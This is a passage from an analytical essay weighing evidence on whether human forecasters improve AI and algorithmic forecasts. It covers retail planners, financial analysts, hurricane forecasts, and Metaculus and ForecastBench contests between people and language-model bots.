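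The details resemble those in the older studies. Large increases, such as doubling the forecast for a product in one store, were common and often wrong. Large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Planners edited more when a product was expensive, fresh or discounted. They also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the system had already accounted for, as in the December example of double counting.

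By the benchmark above, a success rate of one half is probably better than chance for edits this large. The planners may well have had some information, or at least a sense of the system's bias, but lost the benefit by making increases that were too big. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell. Estimating the best weight on the edits, separately for increases and decreases, would settle it.

KLU quotes Hoberg as saying that in certain cases planners know things the system can't, such as a local event or a competitor's move, and that the odds of a better forecast then rise to more than 70%. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't test it because they cover products, weather and holidays, not the planners' reasons. The researchers used random forests and decision trees, which search for combinations of conditions under which edits tend to succeed. A group picked this way for its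 high success rate will usually do somewhat less well on new data. Being able to predict which edits succeed from recorded variables also doesn't show that the planners had unrecorded knowledge. A better check would be to pair store-days with the same inputs and swap the edits, as in ExpertTest. With 1.5 million edits, there should be plenty of close matches.

*Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) followed a bakery business for 69 months, covering more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions, as it introduced an AI system for forecasting sales. Staff quickly came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. Errors rose when staff overrode it, which suggests that their changes made the forecasts less accurate.

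But the bakery's forecasts also fell over time, and its sales fell with them. Fahse and Schmitt connect this to the system's purpose, which was to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction. Suppose customers want 100 loaves. If the shop bakes 90, it sells 90, and the forecast of 90 looks perfect. If a manager overrides the system and bakes 110, the shop sells 100 and the recorded error is 10, so the override looks like a mistake even though the shop sold ten more loaves. A system that learns from its own sales records would forecast 90 again.

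Managers probably also override more often on unusual days, when forecasts tend to be less accurate anyway, so comparing overridden forecasts with all the others would be unfair to the managers. The bakery's data are therefore good evidence that the system predicted recorded sales better than the staff did, but weaker evidence that the overrides hurt the business.

People also edit differently when they know the forecast comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, collected about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. The retailer changed the label and the forecasts together, so the field data alone couldn't isolate the effect of the AI label. The researchers also ran two laboratory experiments, where they could hold performance equal.

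Managers lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, whether an AI or a traditional system had produced them. They made larger corrections after an AI system performed poorly than after a traditional system performed equally poorly. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more of AI. Managers noticed when the algorithms improved, and edited the forecasts less.

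These results don't show whether the edits made the forecasts more accurate, but they do show why a firm's old estimate of the best weight to give a manager's edits can go out of date when the firm changes its software. For example, a manager's edits might consist of a useful part, with an average square of 100, and a reaction to the last error that is unrelated to the next one, with an average square of 50. The best weight is then 100/150, or 0.67, and keeping the whole edit lowers the mean squared error by 50. Suppose the label "AI" makes the manager react more strongly, without changing what the manager knows, so that the average square of the useless part rises to 150. The best weight then drops to 0.4, and keeping the whole edit raises the mean squared error by 50.

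### Letting the researcher choose who edits

In the records so far, planners chose which forecasts to change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, took that choice away. They worked with a consumer goods company that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The retailer's 1,888 products from this supplier each went at random into one of three groups and stayed there for 50 weeks:

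- Under automation, the system made the forecast and nobody changed it.
- Under adjustable automation, people stepped in only at the main stages.
- Under what the researchers call augmentation, people could intervene at every stage.

The process had six stages, from converting the retailer's product codes to releasing the final forecast. The system combined a neural network with a standard time-series method. Fifteen forecasters, all with more than four years' experience in online retail, were each responsible for particular product categories. They could check the company's databases and talk to colleagues in marketing or production. They might learn, for example, that a factory was about to re-route a product to another distribution center.

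Human involvement helped most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The researchers had predicted this. People tend to see patterns in recent noise, which matters most for short horizons and for products with little history. When forecasting an established product months ahead, they can draw on what they know about its life cycle.

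This study randomly assigned which products' forecasts people could change, so it is a fairer test than most of whether human involvement improves accuracy. It doesn't show whether the useful involvement came from new information or from better use of the data the system already had.

However, Revilla and colleagues based their analysis on the most recent result for each product, from week 50. That week fell in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand in China was not typical. The 1,888 products were also all exposed to the same events, so by the argument about shared shocks in the last section, their results for a single week may be only as informative as a handful of independent ones. The result would be much more convincing if it held in several months.

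*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an FM magazine article by Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers, describes a car parts retailer that sells nearly half a million different parts. A typical store has room for about 25,000 of them. A model recommends which to stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it. In the product category the researchers studied, managers overruled it in about 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions they overruled the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in another 10% they accepted its recommendation when they might have improved on it.

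Judged by direction, only about 10 of every 48 overrides, roughly one in five, look justified. Yet the researchers also report that managers' discretion improved decisions about new products and parts with volatile demand, where the Chinese experiment suggests it would help least.

The two studies measured different things. Managers at the car parts company chose which cases to override, and were somewhat more likely to override on new or volatile parts, where the model has little information. In the experiment, the researchers decided where people could intervene, including on products the forecasters had no special knowledge of. People may help on the new products they choose to change but do harm on new products in general. The managers were also deciding whether to stock a part at all, which is a coarser question than the experiment's question of how many units will sell next week.

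The managers' incentives mattered as well. Some stores belong to independent owners, who are careful with cash and suspect the model of being a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they removed a part 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent ones. The removals at independent stores were worse decisions, because the parts would probably have sold. A store can't sell a part it doesn't stock, so any judgement about a missing part relies on an estimate of what it would have sold.

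Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*. At another seller of car parts, they let merchants overrule the algorithm for some products but not others. Profit fell by almost 6% where merchants could overrule it. Merchants' changes raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature ones. This fits the idea that human judgment helps most where past data are a poor guide to the future.

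Profit rose instead in the later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. This may be because merchants there could change only the forecasts that went into the algorithm, which then calculated the order, taking costs and stock into account. But the two experiments also involved different products and merchants, so this is only one possible reason for the opposite results.

### Financial analysts against models trained on public data

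Stock analysts usually publish their own forecasts of a company's earnings instead of editing a machine's, so researchers can test directly what the analysts' knowledge adds to a model trained on public data.

Ye (2025), in the preliminary draft *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, examines whether human experts improve or degrade machine forecasts across 47 countries and more than 200 economic shocks, including the 2008 financial crisis and Argentina's 2001 default. The analyst forecasts come from a database of over 20 million. Ye trains models on public information, including more than 200 variables about each firm, to predict both the firm's earnings and the analyst's forecast of them. Ye then applies a method by De Silva and Thesmar to the remaining differences to separate bias, noise and "soft information", Ye's term for what analysts know that the public data don't capture.

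Suppose models use public data to predict that a company will earn $2.00 a share and that an analyst will forecast $2.10. The 10-cent difference is the analyst's predictable upward bias. The analyst actually forecasts $1.80, which is 30 cents below the predicted $2.10. That departure mixes soft information with noise, and a single forecast can't separate them. But if, over many forecasts, earnings fall 15 cents below the model's prediction, on average, for every 30 cents of downward departure, then about half of a typical departure is information. This slope of 0.5 is the same as the optimal weight on an edit, with the predictable bias already removed.

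At the start of a shock, analysts predicted near-term earnings better than the machine because they had soft information. As the shock went on, their forecasts became more biased and noisier, and the machine became more accurate than they were. In Ye's account of the 2020 pandemic, analysts who expected a swift resolution did better than the algorithms early on, but the machine's forecasts were more accurate later, as the mood turned pessimistic.

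The analysts' advantage was larger in developing economies, where companies disclose less. It also faded faster there, because bias and noise grew more quickly. Researchers have usually found stock analysts too optimistic, but Ye finds that they systematically underestimate earnings in markets with little transparent information. Analysts' bias in one country is therefore a bad basis for correcting forecasts in another.

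Ye's study gives this section's most direct evidence on the information analysts add, because its method separates that information from the analysts' accuracy. But the result is easy to overinterpret. Ye counts as soft information both insider knowledge and some public data that are merely hard to obtain in smaller economies. An analyst who reads a local filing missing from the international databases has an edge over Ye's models, but a firm could remove that edge by buying or collecting the filing. Ye also uses language models to turn text into further inputs for the machine. The more of an analyst's soft information is already written down, the more of it such inputs could capture.

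In the Chinese retail experiment, people helped most with long-horizon forecasts of established products, whereas analysts had an advantage in the short term but lost it at longer horizons. So a rule such as "let people edit the distant forecasts" won't transfer from one business to another. People probably help most at the horizon their knowledge applies to. An analyst may have heard from management about the current quarter, while a product planner knows that a brand is near the end of its life, which hardly affects next week's sales.

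In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), Cao, Jiang and colleagues built an AI analyst from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts did. The AI did better where there was a lot of transparent information, while people did better where knowledge of the institution was crucial, for example at companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands.

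When the two were combined, the analysts' forecasts added significantly to the machine's, and the combination made far fewer extreme errors than analysts alone. The machine's forecasts beat those of most analysts but did not encompass them, meaning that the analysts still knew things the machine's forecasts did not capture.

### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

Weather services, unlike most companies, keep the records needed to compare human forecasts with model forecasts. Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center look at many models and then issue an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, the center scores its own forecasts and the models' forecasts on the same cases.

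The center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare that season's official forecasts with the average of a set of forecasts from a Google DeepMind model. The table gives average errors in nautical miles for the storm's position (track) and in knots for its maximum wind (intensity), with the official forecast first in each pair.

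| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

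The AI model's track forecasts were generally more accurate than the official ones. In the Atlantic, its errors were 15% to 18% lower between one and three days out. Cangialosi and colleagues call this a slight advantage, which seems an understatement. In the eastern Pacific, the AI model's advantage appeared at longer lead times and reached 27% at four days. The official forecasts were more accurate only at five days in the Atlantic and, by tiny margins, at the shortest lead times in the Pacific.

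The forecasters predicted intensity about as well as the AI model in the Atlantic and beat it at every range in the eastern Pacific, by 19% at three days. In the eastern Pacific, though, the best of the center's consensus forecasts, which combine several models, were about as good as the forecasters' official forecasts.

The comparison puts many models at a disadvantage, because official forecasts come out three hours after the nominal start of each cycle and many models finish running too late to help. For those models, the center takes the previous run, 6 or 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position. The label for DeepMind's model, GDMI, follows the naming pattern of these shifted versions. If it is one of them, the AI model's track forecasts were more accurate even though they used older data than the forecasters had.

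These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and the AI model missed the first two, so the 103 Atlantic forecasts for three days ahead cover at most about 11 storms. If any two forecasts for the same storm have a correlation of 0.5, the 103 forecasts provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. The center published no significance test for the difference.

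A second season gave similar results, though. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6, DeepMind's five-day track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% lower than the official forecast's. The two were again about level on intensity, where a consensus forecast that continually corrects the models' biases did best. Most of the storms were probably in the Pacific, since the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) from NOAA, the center's parent agency.

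The AI model got good publicity from that hurricane, Isaias. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. A single storm can't show much about skill, and this comparison is with other models, not with the official forecast.

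### Did the forecasters add anything?

The AI model predicted the storm's track better than the forecasters did, but they could still have had something to add to it, as could the expert with ten products. The test is whether the official forecast tends to depart from the AI forecast in the right direction. For positions on a map, a and e become arrows. The edit a runs from the AI model's position to the official one, and the error e runs from the AI model's position to where the storm went. The product a × e becomes the dot product of the two arrows, and the best weight is still the average of this product divided by the average squared length of a.

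For example, suppose the official forecast is 30 miles north of the AI model's, and the storm ends up 40 miles north and 30 miles east of the position the AI model forecast. The dot product is 30 × 40 = 1,200 and the squared edit is 900. The edit cuts the miss from 50 miles to about 32. The center's database of forecasts and storm positions has all the data for this calculation, but Cangialosi and colleagues report only average errors, which aren't enough to answer the question.

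The reported results are consistent with forecasters making partial use of the AI model. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official track error at two days was 49.2 miles, compared with 41.4 for the AI model and 52.5 for the best consensus forecast. Over 2023–25, the official forecasts were only about as good as the consensus forecasts. They may have done better in 2025 because forecasters had an excellent new model and gave it some weight. Forecasters had no long record of its performance, so relying on it entirely would have been rash.

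Forecasters may also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts consistent. Models can swing from one run to the next, and people who have to decide on evacuations need a stable forecast. According to Lowry, the center accepts some loss of accuracy for this reason. During Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, the AI model had much lower track errors than the official forecast, but its forecasts at first jumped around far more. An accuracy test counts the forecasters' caution as error, even though they, like the retailer's planners who entered safe stock levels, were partly aiming for something other than accuracy.

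Consistency can't explain all of the errors. The official five-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 were on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, against a total average miss of 162. Over the previous five years the same average displacement was only 11 nautical miles, so a correction based on past records would have done almost nothing. The 2025 bias came from that year's storms, or from how the models and forecasters handled them, and nobody could have measured it until the season was over.

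The strongest evidence that forecasters add value comes from the hardest cases, such as rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds rise by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. For the Atlantic storms of 2023–25 in which this occurred or was forecast, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models at almost every lead time. They also caught a larger share of the episodes and scored better on an index that Cangialosi and colleagues use to penalize false alarms as well as misses. The index divides correct forecasts of rapid intensification by all the times it was forecast, observed or both.

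DeepMind's model was included only in the last of those three seasons, so these results show that people improved on conventional guidance but not whether they improved on the best AI. The same limit applies to the size of a storm's wind field, where the official forecasts beat the consensus in both oceans.

Forecasters clearly improved on one AI model, the European weather centre's. It also had lower track errors than the official forecast in 2025, but basically no skill on intensity, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), a report by the Florida broadcaster Local 10. A forecaster who knows this can use the model's track and ignore its wind speed, but a simple rule that weights each model by its past errors for each quantity could do the same. The European centre has since found a correction that cut the model's intensity error to a third in tests on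 2025 storms, according to Lowry. Once a correction like that goes into use, knowing about the flaw no longer helps the forecaster.

In some storms, the human and machine contributions were hard to separate. For Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025, the official forecast outperformed nearly every model, and its average five-day error was about half the norm for 2020–24. According to NOAA slides, DeepMind's model was comparable or slightly better. Since the forecasters could see that model's forecast, the results don't show how well they would have done without it.

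### Beside experiments on people working with AI

The largest summary of such experiments is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

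The hurricane results loosely fit that pattern. The official forecasts were less accurate than the AI model on storm track, where the model had its largest lead over the other models. On intensity, they roughly matched it in the Atlantic, where its lead was smaller, and beat it in the eastern Pacific, where it had no lead. But neither the hurricane data nor the retail data can show complementarity in the strict sense, because nobody knows how well the forecasters would have done without any models.

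The meta-analysis also sets a hard standard, because it compares the combination of human and machine with whichever does better alone. A planner who edits forecasts from poor software can make them much more accurate and still fall short of this standard if the planner would have done even better working alone. Luck makes the standard harder to meet in small experiments. The better of the two scores is partly the luckier one, so a combination that is exactly as good as the better of the two will on average seem slightly worse.

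In most of these experiments the person saw the AI's answer and had the last word, so a loss doesn't prove that the person had nothing to contribute. Suppose the machine misses by 4 units and the person, working alone, would miss by 10 in the same direction. Any compromise between them misses by more than 4. The person helps only when their errors tend to be in the opposite direction, or when something limits how far they can move the forecast. In Cao and colleagues' study, a model set the weights, and combining the analysts' forecasts with the machine's did better than the machine alone, which had beaten most of the analysts.

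## Results when people and language models forecast events

Forecasting tournaments allow a cleaner comparison than hurricane records do. People and AI systems answer the same questions about future events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, and in some tournaments the two groups work separately.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions without human help. Metaculus picks the professionals for their records on the platform, and the ten best bots for their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, so luck in the qualifying round doesn't carry over into the match. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden from the bots.

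On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

For example, if the bots gave the event a 50% chance and the professionals gave it 60%, the bots score −18. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score in each match:

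| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots in Q2 2025 was equivalent to the professionals giving 61% to outcomes that the bots gave 50%. In summer 2026, it was equivalent to the professionals giving 50.1% to outcomes that the bots gave 50%.

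The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would differ by at least this much in more than nine matches out of ten. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could still be about 6 points better. The improvement since spring could also be chance (p = 0.784). The large change came between Q2 2025 and spring 2026.

Individual professionals still held the top four places in the summer ranking. They held six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Only the best bots are close to them. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

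AI systems have also done well in Metaculus's open tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, they held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but likens these results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

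### A baseline from 2024

ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* tests the hypothesis that each leading system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is close to the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the hypothesis.

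The benchmark has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from series such as stock prices and economic statistics, for which a machine can look up large amounts of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned to collect a new round of predictions in fall 2026.

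The sharpest criticism comes from *Not So Fast* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in whether people or machines forecast better. It objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. It also says that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment suspects that the AI systems copied market prices. Forecasts from an earlier language model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

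The objection about the old baseline is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, where professionals answered new questions in 2026 and could discuss them with each other. Good Judgment cited the Metaculus professionals' large lead over the models, which held through Q2 2025 but had almost disappeared in the 2026 results. The objection that systems may copy market prices is harder to dismiss, because a system that does so scores as well as the market without adding information.

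By November 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialized AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind them.

### How weaker models improved stronger forecasts

These contests test whether one forecaster could replace another. They don't show whether the professionals would improve the bots' forecasts or the bots would improve theirs, because a forecaster can lose and still know something useful, like the expert with ten products.

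*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) defines two measures of what a language model adds to an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The model's replacement advantage is how much lower its loss is than the existing forecast's. Its combination value is the largest reduction in loss available from moving the existing forecast a fixed share of the way towards the model's. The paper calls the best share the optimal weight, λ*, writes the existing forecast as m, and calls the model's disagreement with it the edit.

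The test used 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, each with an existing forecast from one of nine sources. Two were prediction markets, two were crowds of forecasters, and five were data series for which standard statistical models supplied the probability. Four language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, also answered every question. They received only the question, the date and the rules for settling the question, with no access to the web or the existing forecast.

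The method for combining the forecasts has five steps:

1. For each question, collect the earlier questions whose outcomes were already known on the forecast date.
2. Find the weights on the existing forecast and the four models, adding up to one, that give the lowest squared error on those earlier questions, with a small penalty on large weights.
3. Do the same using only earlier questions from the same source.
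4. Mix the two sets of weights. If the source has n earlier questions, its own weights get a share of n/(n + 50), so they count for half at 50 questions and for 90% at 450.
5. Recalibrate the result against past forecasts. For example, if only 70% of the events forecast at 80% happened, turn 80% into 70%.

Every forecast uses only outcomes known at the time, so the method never fits its weights to the question it is about to score.

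| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Four language models combined | 0.0873 |
| Existing forecast and models, same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Existing forecast and models, weights adjusted by source | 0.0732 |

On its own, the best language model had a loss 24.94% higher than that of the existing forecast. Yet adding the models to the existing forecast lowered the loss by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. The benchmark is the existing forecast after recalibration, so this gain excludes any improvement from correcting a consistent bias in that forecast. With a different recalibration method, the gain is about 3.1%.

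The gain was about 5% on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and 7% on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform. It was also about 5% on the 912 crowd questions taken from ForecastBench. On Polymarket, a large real-money market, it was 0.6%, which could have been due to chance.

Markets and crowds with fewer participants had more to gain from the models' forecasts. The models got a combined weight of 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the lowest participation, compared with 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. For example, if a market puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and the models put it at 55%, the combined forecast before recalibration would be 67% in a thin market and 69.6% in a busy one. A busy market probably already reflects most of the information in the models' forecasts, though the difference could also be due to something else related to participation,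 such as the kind of question that attracts traders.

Showing the models the existing forecast first made their forecasts more accurate but less useful in combination. The Brier score of the models' forecasts alone improved from 0.102 to 0.098, while their combination value fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84.

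This is another case of anchoring. If the models had anchored to the same degree every time, the combination value wouldn't have changed, so they must have reduced useful disagreements more than useless ones or shifted their forecasts by erratic amounts.

Two problems make the 3.35% less certain. First, the models made their forecasts after the events. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training data ended, but they can't rule out that some later information reached the models. If a model had information about an outcome, its disagreement with the market would look like good forecasting. Second, a separate test on 1,173 later questions gave a similar gain of 0.0023, but its interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Tiwari and colleagues estimate that a reliable test needed about 1,800 independent events, and this one had 947.

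The four models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and they had no search tools. A current system with search would be more accurate, but it might find the market price and copy it.

### People who saw the machine's forecast

Older experiments tested the opposite arrangement, in which people see a machine's forecast before giving their own. The largest was part of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored to test whether machine models could improve crowd forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry, a system called SAGE, and its trial from April to November 2019.

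The trial had 398 questions about politics, disease, economics and science. SAGE's 547 forecasters, recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks, earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- The first group saw historical data.
- The second group also saw the forecast of a standard time-series model.
- The third group could also change the model's settings.

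The charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. A control group of 538 people forecast on a different platform without either.

SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, 10% better than the best control method's 0.3398, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. Benjamin and colleagues later found that applying SAGE's way of averaging people's forecasts to the control group closed 31% of this gap. Adding SAGE's own forecasters to the pool brought the total to 97%, and adding the machine forecasts accounted for only the remaining 3%.

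SAGE's winning method drew on both groups, a total of 1,085 people, compared with 538 in the control. Some of the middle part may have come from people who learned from seeing the machine's forecast, but much of it could be due to the larger crowd.

A narrower comparison avoids the difference in crowd size. On questions where SAGE's strongest model was available, people who could see model forecasts produced a combined forecast with a 6% better Brier score than people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecasts to the average improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

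On average, forecasters who saw the model's forecasts did no better than the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts helped only skilled forecasters. They compare the score at the top quarter of each group, which was −0.537 with model forecasts and −0.486 in the control group. Scores are in standard deviations, and lower is better. But scores were more spread out in the group that saw the model's forecasts, and a wider spread would by itself improve the score at the top quarter. So this comparison is weak support for their conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

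The model was most useful for saving labor. When the researchers randomly removed forecasters to simulate a crowd spread over more questions, including the model's forecasts kept the average forecast from getting much worse. The winning method gave the model the same weight as eight average forecasters on time-series questions and four on the rest.

SAGE used simple statistical models, and the team found that complicated methods usually did worse because there were too few questions with known outcomes to train them on. SAGE's results are now mostly of historical interest, as are those of the next trial, which used a language model from 2023.

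Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 people online and kept 991 after excluding those who failed an attention check or didn't use the assistant. Each person forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023, such as the number of commercial flights in operation. They did so while chatting with one of three AI assistants, assigned at random:

- A good assistant ran on GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters.
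- A deliberately poor assistant ran on the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.
- A control assistant ran on a much weaker model, with instructions not to make forecasts at all.

| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |
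| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The good assistant cut the average error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is odd, because the poor assistant was less accurate on all six questions when the researchers asked it directly. Its forecasts were off by 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the good one.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, may explain much of the puzzle. Many people seem to have confused this with the price of a bitcoin and entered numbers that were far too low. The poor assistant tended to suggest higher numbers, which were more accurate in this case. Without this question, the good assistant cut the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question only after seeing the data, so this explanation is plausible but needs to be tested in a new experiment.

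The trial's 991 participants make it look more precise than it is. They all forecast the same six outcomes, so a bias that by chance suited one outcome could change a whole group's result, as happened with the Bitcoin question. Fixing this would take more questions rather than more participants.

The control group's assistant refused to forecast, so the trial can't separate the benefit of good advice from the benefit of hearing any number of roughly the right size. The second benefit may be why even bad advice helped.

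Schoenegger and colleagues found no evidence that the assistants helped weaker forecasters most, and no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts too alike to average well, though the researchers had expected both effects.

Neither trial was designed to show whether people improved the machine's forecast. SAGE compared machine-assisted people with unassisted people, and Schoenegger and colleagues compared people with different assistants. Showing whether people improved the forecast would require comparing their forecasts with the machine's alone, on the same questions and with the same error measure. Schoenegger and colleagues also asked their assistants for forecasts directly, but reported those errors as percentages of the outcome, which can't be compared with the scaled errors in the table.

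They also warned that any benefit from human involvement might be temporary. By the account they cite, people were much stronger than computers at chess before 1994, could still help as partners for about ten years, and were much weaker after 2004.

### Could a weaker person improve a stronger AI?

Tiwari and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on which forecast comes from a machine, so a person who is less accurate than an AI system could still improve its forecasts, in the same way that their weak models improved the markets' forecasts.

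The condition follows from the optimal weight. If e is the AI's error and the person's forecast replaces the AI's, the edit is the AI's error minus the person's. The average of a × e is therefore the AI's mean squared error minus the average product of the two errors. This is positive, and the person deserves some weight, when

correlation of the two errors < AI's typical error / person's typical error

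The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the correlation is the average product of the person's and the AI's errors, divided by both typical errors. If the person's Brier score is 25% higher than the AI's, about the same disadvantage as the best language model had, the AI's typical error is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, times the person's. The person can then improve the AI's forecast if the correlation is below 0.89.

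| Correlation of errors | Best weight on a person whose loss is 25% higher | Cut in the AI's loss | Cut if both are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 7% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 2.4% | 10% |
| 0.9 | about 0 | about 0% | 5% |

For yes-or-no events, errors are likely to be highly correlated even when the forecasters work separately. If one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens, both have large errors in the same direction. This shared error limits how much any combination of their forecasts can improve accuracy.

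The last column matters for the Metaculus contest. When two forecasters are equally accurate, the best combination is their simple average, which is more accurate than either unless they make identical errors. If the professionals and the bots are equally accurate, averaging the two teams' forecasts should therefore improve on both, by an amount that depends on how correlated their errors are. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging would cut squared error by 2.5%.

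Metaculus's contest already collects suitable data for this test, because professionals and bots forecast the same questions and the bots never see the professionals' answers. By the sample-size rule n = 6.2/r², detecting a 2.5% cut in forecast error (r² = 0.025) takes about 250 questions. The spring match had 99 shared questions, so this would take about two and a half seasons of that size. An analyst could pool several seasons, but the bots change between them, so the best weight to give the professionals' forecasts would change too.

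The professionals may not be a purely human benchmark. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This probably makes their errors more like the bots', so combining the two sets of forecasts would help less. To test what people know on their own, researchers would have to ask them to forecast without AI.

The AIA Forecaster report, which combined an AI system's forecasts with market prices, comes closest to testing the reverse case. On market questions from ForecastBench, the market price was a weaker forecast than the AI's. By the same formulas, giving the price its estimated weight of 0.13 would reduce the AI's loss by less than 1%, but the weight estimate was too uncertain to show whether the price added anything.

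A market price also differs from the judgment of a skilled forecaster who has thought about the AI's answer. The hybrid confirmation tree did worse than the machine alone on two sets of geopolitical forecasts, but it counts people's judgments as votes instead of weighting them, so it can't make small corrections to the machine's forecasts. How much skilled forecasters would add to the best AI systems of 2026 therefore hasn't been measured yet.

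### Where experts might still know more

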